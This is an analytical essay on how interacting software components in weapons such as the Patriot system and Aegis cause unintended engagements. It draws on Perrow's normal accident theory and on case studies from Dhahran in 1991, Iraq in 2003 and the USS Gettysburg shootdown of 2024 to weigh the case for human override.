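# Unforeseen interactions between software systems in weapons, and the case for human override

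## The argument and the terms it uses

Modern weapons depend on software at almost every step between detecting a target and hitting it. In an air defence battery, for example, one program turns radar echoes into tracks, another classifies each track as friend, enemy or unknown, and a third aims and fires the missile. The battery may also exchange data with ships, aircraft and other batteries, and it faces an opponent whose software its designers have never seen. Some weapons of this kind can pick a target and attack it without waiting for a person. Since 2013, computing experts and defence researchers have developed a fairly specific argument about whether anyone can make such weapons safe. This is a question of engineering and organisation, separate from the ethical and legal question of whether anyone should use them.

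The argument for human override starts from the claim that interacting programs sometimes behave in ways that none of their designers foresaw, even when each works as specified. Tests before deployment cannot find all of these cases, because there are far more possible combinations of circumstances than anyone can try. Some failures will therefore first appear in use, so a person must be able to step in and stop the weapon.

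The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. If unforeseen failures are bound to reach the battlefield, a military needs some protection that does not depend on predicting what will go wrong. Saying that this protection should be a person is a further claim, which assumes that the person will notice the trouble, understand it well enough to choose the right action, and act in time. People who accept the rest of the argument still disagree about this claim.

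### Autonomous weapons and human control

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). "Engage" is the military word for attack. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a stop button may still be autonomous. The department kept this definition from its first policy, issued in 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

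The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adopted nearly the same definition but noted that states had not agreed on one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described the meaning of the term as disputed. The UNIDIR paper also cautions that if software helps to choose targets and plan the strike before launch, a definition that starts at activation will miss failures that begin earlier.

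Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three forms of human control, which differ in what a person can do once a weapon is running. With a human in the loop, the machine does a task, then waits for approval before continuing. The American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases, tracks them automatically, but an operator checks each target and presses a button before it fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. At least 30 countries have defensive systems with such a mode, because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than a crew can approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise or correct the weapon while it works. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a munition that circles for more than two and a half hours in search of enemy radars and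 dives into the one it finds, and that its crew may be unable to recall after launch.

Human override, the ability to halt, redirect or disable a weapon after activation, works differently in each arrangement. An operator in the loop can prevent an attack by withholding approval. An operator on the loop has to notice that something is wrong and intervene when the weapon may already be firing. An operator out of the loop cannot override the weapon until it lands, crashes or runs out of ammunition. These differences do not depend on how sophisticated the software is. Scharre observes, for example, that a household thermostat works entirely out of the loop while its owner is away.

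Officials use these phrases loosely. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine described current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipated systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The second arrangement is a human on the loop. But when asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

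### Failure without a broken part

Scharre uses "failure" to mean that an autonomous weapon no longer behaves as its operator intended. As UNIDIR notes, the weapon may keep functioning in a very altered way, which is usually worse than if it stopped working.

Militaries worry most about unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 policy, which Scharre quotes, also counts collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the later version of that policy, lists among its purposes minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. Friendly fire and civilian deaths are the obvious cases. A less obvious one is an attack on a lawful target, such as an enemy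 radar, during a crisis in which the commander did not want to start shooting.

Some unintended engagements happen because a sensor burns out or a programmer gets a line of code wrong. An interaction failure comes from how the parts affect each other, and it can occur even when no single part has broken. Suppose the tracking program in an air defence battery removes an aircraft's "friendly" label whenever its identification signal is missing for a few seconds, to avoid relying on stale data. Suppose also that the firing program treats any fast, unlabelled object heading for the battery as an enemy missile, because real missiles leave very little time to respond. Both rules are sensible, but together they make a friendly aircraft a target if it loses its signal behind a hill while flying home towards the battery. An inspector who checked either program against its specification would find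 nothing wrong.

Engineers can guard well against a part breaking by making it stronger, testing it for longer or fitting a spare. These remedies do much less against interactions between parts, and a spare adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The idea that some systems by their nature produce accidents of this kind comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow traced the accidents to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other outside the sequence the designers planned, often where the operators cannot see it. In a tightly coupled system, there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in Perrow's words as UNIDIR quotes them, so what happens in one directly affects the other.

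Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A complex system with slack will surprise its operators, but they have time to work out what is happening and improvise, or perhaps bend a rule. In a tightly coupled system with simple connections, problems spread fast, but along routes that engineers can foresee and block. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators face problems that nobody expected and have no time to understand them. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because such a system will have one sooner or later, though these accidents may be very rare. Scharre stresses that designers often cannot calculate the rate beforehand.

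Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. As Scharre retells it, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag for yet another system hid the light that showed it was closed. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, but the core kept producing heat. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

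This story both supports and complicates the argument about weapons. Small faults in unrelated equipment combined in a way that nobody had predicted, as the argument requires. But people were present throughout, with the authority and the controls to intervene, and for more than two hours they did not know what to do. UNIDIR adds that they disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

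High reliability theorists disagree with Perrow's pessimism. They argue that organisations with the right structure and management can run even extremely hazardous technology very safely, and they cite aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which have fewer accidents than one would expect. UNIDIR reproduces a comparison of the two theories by the political scientist Scott Sagan. High reliability theorists believe backups make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while Perrow believed they make the system harder to understand and tempt people to take risks. The two sides also disagree about who should decide in an emergency. High reliability theorists want people on the spot to be free to respond to surprises. Perrow agreed that complex systems require this freedom, but he held that tightly coupled systems require central control and that an organisation cannot have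 both.

UNIDIR doubts that the optimistic model carries over to autonomous weapons. The doubt seems reasonable, because the model relies on the habits and vigilance of crews, and these weapons are meant to operate largely without crews. But Perrow's theory also has a weakness. It provides no unit for measuring complexity or coupling and predicts accidents only "sooner or later", so even a long, clean safety record cannot refute it. The theory explains why some accidents take everyone by surprise, but it gives a military planner very little idea of how many to expect.

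### From a call for a ban to the human as fail-safe

In October 2013, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-profit group of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and roboticists formed in 2009, issued an early public warning about interacting weapons software. It collected 272 signatures from experts in 37 countries, including the machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement, published in full in ICRAC's *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013), is mostly about whether robots could identify targets accurately and judge how much force is proportionate, and who would answer for what they did. In one short paragraph, the signatories ask how "devices controlled by complex algorithms will interact" and warn that such interactions could create "unstable and unpredictable behavior" that might start or escalate conflicts or harm civilians.

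The statement describes no mechanism and cites no case. It also calls for more than a power of override. It seeks a ban on weapons that can fire "without a human effectively in the decision loop", and a supervisor with a stop button might well not count as effectively in the loop.

The argument takes its mechanism from accident research. Both 2016 reports cite a talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems that John Borrie, a researcher at the UN institute UNIDIR, gave in New York in October 2014. The reports are not independent of each other. Scharre, who worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thanked Borrie for commenting on his draft, and UNIDIR thanked Scharre for taking part in the expert meeting behind its paper. Scharre had also led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), in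 *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Despite their shared source and contacts, the two reports disagree about the human operator.

Scharre leaves law and ethics aside. He assumes that an autonomous weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions, and asks what happens when it fails. He argues that complex autonomous systems are usually predictable, contrary to a common complaint, and may well be safe, but that people cannot establish with confidence where that good behaviour stops. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he said this also applies to software that only follows written rules, since a complex, tightly coupled system can behave in ways nobody expected even if it does not learn. Systems that learn from data make the problem worse because no one wrote their rules.

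Scharre's case for a human operator is based on this uncertainty about boundaries. In his account, to control an autonomous system, the operator must be able to predict what it will do, so as to use it only where it will work, and to correct it when it goes wrong. An operator who does not know where the boundary lies will sometimes use the weapon outside it, and control then depends entirely on the ability to correct the weapon. A good track record is only limited reassurance, because most of it will have come from conditions inside the boundary.

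Scharre presents the human as a fail-safe, someone who may not be able to prevent a failure but can limit the damage. In Perrow's terms, a person who approves each attack puts slack back into the system by separating each engagement from the next. A circuit breaker on a stock exchange works similarly, halting trading before one fall in prices sets off another. He argues that people suit this role because, unlike software, they can depart from their instructions when a situation makes no sense.

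UNIDIR accepts Perrow's diagnosis but concludes that teams of humans and machines would not be enough on their own, because the operator may have a poor picture of what the software is doing and too little time to correct it. UNIDIR and Scharre disagree partly because their reports apply different standards. UNIDIR asks whether a human operator can prevent accidents, whereas Scharre mainly claims that one can keep a single accident from turning into many. Both could be right about a weapon that fires slowly and waits for approval. They disagree less about a fast weapon that does not wait, because Scharre grants that speed can make supervision worthless. He compares this to a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where handing the wheel to a passenger who has not been paying attention gives "merely the illusion of control".

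## How the parts of one weapon combine to fail

The US Army's Patriot air defence system, in service since 1984, is a useful test of these ideas because official investigators have traced several of its failures step by step and published at least part of their findings. In 1991 a Patriot battery did not fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

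### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station, eight launchers and a communications unit, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). About six batteries make up a battalion, and a coordination centre directs them.

The radar sends out pulses, and the computer records each echo as a position. It joins successive positions into a track, which gives the object's height, speed and direction. To keep tracking a fast object, the computer predicts the window the next echo should come from, called the range gate, and discards everything outside it.

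The computer then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmitters and therefore threatens the battery itself). It bases the classification on the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. IFF is the radio exchange by which military aircraft show that they are friendly. It has five modes, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The two relevant here are Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an open code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

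In semi-automatic mode, a human is then in the loop, while in automatic mode the human is only on the loop, and the battery fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, reports that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where a wrong classification is far more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence the computer's decisions short of halting the engagement.

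### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit assigned to the nearby air base, had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire. The Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and for a battery that moved often and ran for a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia, the battery stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound.

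GAO traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer kept time. Its clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as whole numbers, reaching 3,600,000 after 100 hours. To predict where a Scud would be, the program converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as a third has no exact form in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value was slightly too small. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which made every converted time about one part in a million too short. The error was about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which added up to 0.3433 seconds over 100 hours.

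GAO published the effect on the range gate:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere in the same report, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because either shift was large enough for the system to lose the Scud. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told the auditors that this happens once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli crews had measured a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, which puts the limit at about 20 hours, a fifth of the time Alpha Battery had been running.

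Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, so how long the computer has been on should be irrelevant. If both pulse times are short by one part in a million, so is the interval between them. For pulses a second apart, that would misplace a Scud by less than two millimetres.

Skeel found that programmers had altered the software several times to cope with ballistic missiles. One alteration added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. Before the change, both times in a subtraction contained an error, and the two errors cancelled. Afterwards, the computer was subtracting a time that contained the old error from one that did not, so the whole accumulated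 error of 0.34 seconds ended up in the result.

On this account, Dhahran was an interaction failure. The old conversion was inaccurate but harmless as long as the whole program used it, and the new one was more accurate. The half-finished edit was probably also an ordinary programming mistake that a careful reviewer would have caught. But the reviewer would have had to compare the places where the program used time, because a test of either routine alone would have passed.

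The evidence for the partial update is thinner than its frequent retelling might suggest. GAO does not mention it, although the auditors examined the relevant code, and Skeel does not name his informants. His version is still the more convincing, because it explains why the time since start-up mattered at all. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, worked from GAO's account and reached a compatible conclusion by another route. He found two design faults, the poor number format and the reliance on time since start-up, and argued that correcting either would have avoided the miscalculation. (He also assumed that the battery fired and missed, which is wrong.)

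A human override that could only stop launches would not have helped at Dhahran, because there was no launch to stop. But the crew could have restarted the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Nobody had told them how often to do it. The Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch, and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The office already had the figures it needed to calculate the 20-hour limit, but had not done so.

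GAO says the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right if the tape spent two days in the country before reaching Dhahran.

### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence summary of the British inquiry gives a fairly complete account of what followed.

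Before take-off, the ground crew checked the aircraft's Mode 4 IFF and found it working. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. The navigator checked the switches, which were in the right positions. The crew had no reason to think they needed the procedure for returning with a broken IFF.

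The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning. It also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, and the inquiry thought the missing communications links might have contributed to this. One late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards that seem independent. How much Mode 1 would have helped is uncertain, because a transponder without power might not have replied in any mode.

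The Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The classification criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, including many that Iraq did not have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

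The inquiry named eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". As far as the inquiry could tell, only the aircraft's IFF had broken. The classification software worked as its programmers intended, and the battery crew followed their instructions. The US military's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators also found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement when they fired.

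People made the decision to fire on the Tornado, but this did not save its crew. The British inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. They had the authority to hold fire but almost no information suggesting that they should.

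### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, batteries switched their launchers to standby but left their computers in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target and try to attack it, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready status.

Early on 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 over south-central Iraq when Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) is the fullest public account of the next few moments. Its author, a television reporter, had spent the start of the war with one of the batteries involved but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed Army sources. According to them, the missile symbol looked more credible than earlier false alarms. Several batteries seemed to be tracking the missile, and its predicted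 point of impact was Echo Battery's own position.

The tactical director at the battalion's command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare for an attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and White was killed. Riggs's sources add that the operators could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the Patriots had launched before anyone could check.

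The standby measure had changed what the order did. With the computer on automatic and a target already selected, only the launcher status was preventing an attack. Commanders had in effect put a person back in the loop, but he did not realise that his order would count as approval. This is an especially clear example of Perrow's argument that backups make a system harder to understand.

Accounts differ on what the radar was showing. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes how Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Riggs's sources say that the computer had labelled White's aircraft itself as a missile. The question may stay open, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board (2005), which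 advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents had happened.

Other crews in the same battalion did better, if Riggs's sources are right. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's display changed the symbol for the F/A-18 flying with White from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Despite orders to launch, the battery's officers held their fire to examine the flight data. The next day Echo Battery's display showed fifteen missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Both crews used their judgement as advocates of override would expect, but Alpha was further back and had more time, and Echo's officers had just learned that their display could be wrong.

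Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation had nevertheless blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, reasoning that he could have aborted the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight.

### How many engagements went wrong

Writers on the 2003 war give different failure rates, mostly because they count different events. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and one probably successful. Adding the two shots at friendly aircraft makes eleven, which is presumably how Hawley arrives at "two out of 11". He describes all eleven as engagements of ballistic missiles, but the crew that shot down the Tornado mistook it for an anti-radiation missile.

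Ding gives three out of twelve because he includes an American F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar had locked on to him. The Defense Science Board also lists this among three friendly-fire incidents, but the Patriot did not fire. When Patriots did fire, they attacked the wrong target in two out of eleven cases, or 18 per cent.

That figure is alarming for a system that the board otherwise called a substantial success, but it looks very different against the number of chances to make a mistake. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and "60 fire units" (in practice, batteries). Elsewhere the same summary gives up to 40 American and 22 allied units, so 60 is a round number. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The risk to an aircraft that came within reach of a Patriot must have been higher, since many flights presumably never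 did.

Both rates are correct. The share of bad shots was high partly because enemy targets were rare. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that a Patriot engaged. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error each time could produce a few deaths. It also pointed out that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself.

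### Known defects and unforeseen combinations

Scharre treats the 2003 shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. A simpler explanation is that people knew about the defects and didn't fix them.

For IFF the evidence is strong. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and, before that, in many training exercises, and it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Its other two criticisms also concern standing weaknesses. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share and match their tracks, so that a battery might be "very much alone". And the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, with crews taught to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack far better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more control for operators, with new software,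 displays and training to make that possible. (Such mistakes still happen: in March 2026, as CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American fighters, for reasons then under investigation.)

Ding makes the most systematic case for the simpler explanation. He notes that testers had already found that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and that the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training. He blames procurement, because the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, asked for operators' views only when the design was nearly complete and changing it was slow and expensive. He thinks Dhahran was not a normal accident either, because specialists understood the timing error and had written a correction.

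Ding concedes that the F/A-18 case supports the opposing view, because the ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development. He may be conceding too much. According to Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and an internal Army review later concluded that sharing this experience could have reduced the problem. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait before the war when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there told him that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. By 2 April the battalion already knew about false tracks, but nobody seems to have foreseen what the order to "ready" would do.

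So most of the problems behind these accidents were known to someone beforehand, which undercuts the use of the Patriot as proof that such failures are unforeseeable. Ding's procurement theory is also incomplete, because it does not explain a power fault in a British aircraft, a late shipment of radios or a badly planned return route. No single defect was enough to cause a shootdown. Mode 4 performed poorly throughout the war, yet Patriots fired on almost none of the 41,000 flights.

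The two explanations have similar practical implications for a military. If an accident requires several conditions at once, removing any one of them prevents it, and nobody has to foresee the whole sequence. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply alone would have saved the Tornado. At Dhahran, a warning to restart the computer every few hours would have been enough. Militaries therefore have good reason to repair known defects even when nobody can say what accident they will contribute to.

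Less reassuringly, two of the three failures came from attempts to fix earlier problems. If Skeel is right, the timing error at Dhahran was harmless until programmers partly corrected it. The order that killed White launched missiles by itself only because commanders had put the launchers on standby to prevent another shootdown like the Tornado's.

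## How errors spread between linked friendly systems

Connecting ships, aircraft and batteries so that they share what they know probably prevents many mistakes, and better communications might have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. But on 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had several such links, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F and fired at a second jet. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that it was unclear how this could happen, since the ships in a battle group share radar and radio. The Gettysburg's combat system was one of the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

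### What the links carry

Forces link their sensors and weapons partly because a single ship cannot detect every threat early enough. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 30 kilometres away, which leaves the crew less than two minutes to react. A radar aircraft overhead sees much farther and can pass on what it finds. Forces also link their systems to avoid killing their own people. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

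Link 16 is a radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange tracks, orders and their own positions. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) lets them share the radar measurements themselves, so each can compute the same track from everyone's data. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, combines such data with readings from the ship's own sensors and controls the ship's missiles.

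A ship can recognise a friendly jet by sending an IFF query and waiting for the jet's transponder to answer. It can also rely on Link 16, a network on which each aircraft automatically transmits its identity and exact position. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that this message is called a PPLI.

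Each of these connections can also carry a mistake. If an operator on one ship labels a friendly jet as hostile and shares the track, the jet can appear as hostile on displays across the force. An officer on another ship might take this as confirmation, although both displays depend on the first operator's judgement.

A single faulty sensor can have the same effect. The linked air defences around Washington, D.C. once reacted to an aircraft that was not there. TWZ's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense* traces the scare to one radar, which had duplicated a harmless aeroplane's transponder signal in the wrong place. Human error then made the scare worse. The network did flag the odd track at once and point cameras at the spot, which was a useful check because a camera can show whether an aircraft is there without relying on its transponder.

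The loss of the Tornado showed that a missing identification can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The fault may lie in the ship's own equipment rather than the aircraft's. A crew's response to an unidentified aircraft depends on its orders. Eyer writes that during an air attack like the one on 22 December, the defending ships must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, losing a friendly aircraft's message has much the same effect as labelling the aircraft hostile.

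Even when every message arrives, the computer has to match each one to the right object, which engineers call correlation. Suppose a jet is flying at 250 metres per second and its latest position report is ten seconds old. The report places the jet 2.5 kilometres behind its radar echo. A computer that does not allow for the delay may show two aircraft, one friendly and one unknown, even if the radar, radio and transponder are all working normally.

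### The Gettysburg before the shootdown

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group entered the Red Sea in mid-December 2024 to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes it at length, reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise together to two days.

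The cruiser's equipment was unreliable too. Investigators found that Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. Sailors described frequent trouble with IFF, including old replies that stayed on the display, missing replies in the encrypted Mode 5, and IFF data that did not correlate with CEC. A Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online says the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment. The problems affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, without naming its source.

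On 21 December the strike group attacked targets in Yemen for the first time. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the strikes, and investigators found that members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Air Force Times also reports that the air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit involved.

### From the first strike to the missing cease-fire

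The most detailed published chronology is also in Air Force Times. Its times appear to be in GMT, three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

| Time on 21 December (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches its attack on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two friendly jets |
| Almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

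Defense-Aerospace gives 23:25 as local time, but the Navy dates the shootdown to 22 December, which fits GMT better.

The Houthis hit back sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Fabey writes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the carrier strike group then spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official who said the group shot down two of each. To meet the attack, commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns.

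As the defending jets flew back to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the air battle. The ship was also landing its helicopter, which required the crew to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches. The IFF system malfunctioned, and the watch on duty did not know. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that could have provided a separate view, also had radar trouble.

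Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two that were still flying appeared on the displays as "unknown", and the watch team took them for Houthi cruise missiles. Their course may have made the mistake easier, since a jet landing on a carrier flies towards the ship, as an attacking missile would.

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The second jet was about a minute behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners and prepared to eject as a second missile closed in, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

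The strike group's staff had a warning almost immediately. At 23:25 a military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Under the Navy's "command by negation", ships can act on their own authority while the strike group's commander watches and can overrule them. Eyer notes that either the admiral or his battle watch captain could have stopped the engagement with a simple order. Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that others did call for a cease-fire, but people ignored the calls or did not hear them.

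The order might have stopped the second launch if it had come within the first minute. After that, it could only have protected the third jet and any others still in the air.

### How the ship lost track of its friends

If the published times are all in GMT, Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when the ship fired, so the earlier three-hour outage may not explain the shooting. Investigators separately listed a "Link 16 PPLI issue" among the cruiser's deficiencies. The network may therefore have been running without showing the crew where the jets were.

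Eyer's explanation, in his article for Station HYPO, involves Command and Decision, the part of Aegis that handles information from the IFF system and other sources. He says this program tended to delay PPLI position reports, Mode 5 replies and reports from electronic warfare operators, who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions.

According to Eyer, at least one operator received a friendly IFF reply from the first jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, an operator labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer adds that an Aegis cruiser automatically sends an IFF query before it launches a missile and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. This last safeguard depends on IFF replies, which were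 going missing.

If this account is right, the Gettysburg had fewer independent ways to recognise a friend than its crew would have thought. The position reports, IFF replies and radar emissions came from different equipment, but the ship handled all three with the same program.

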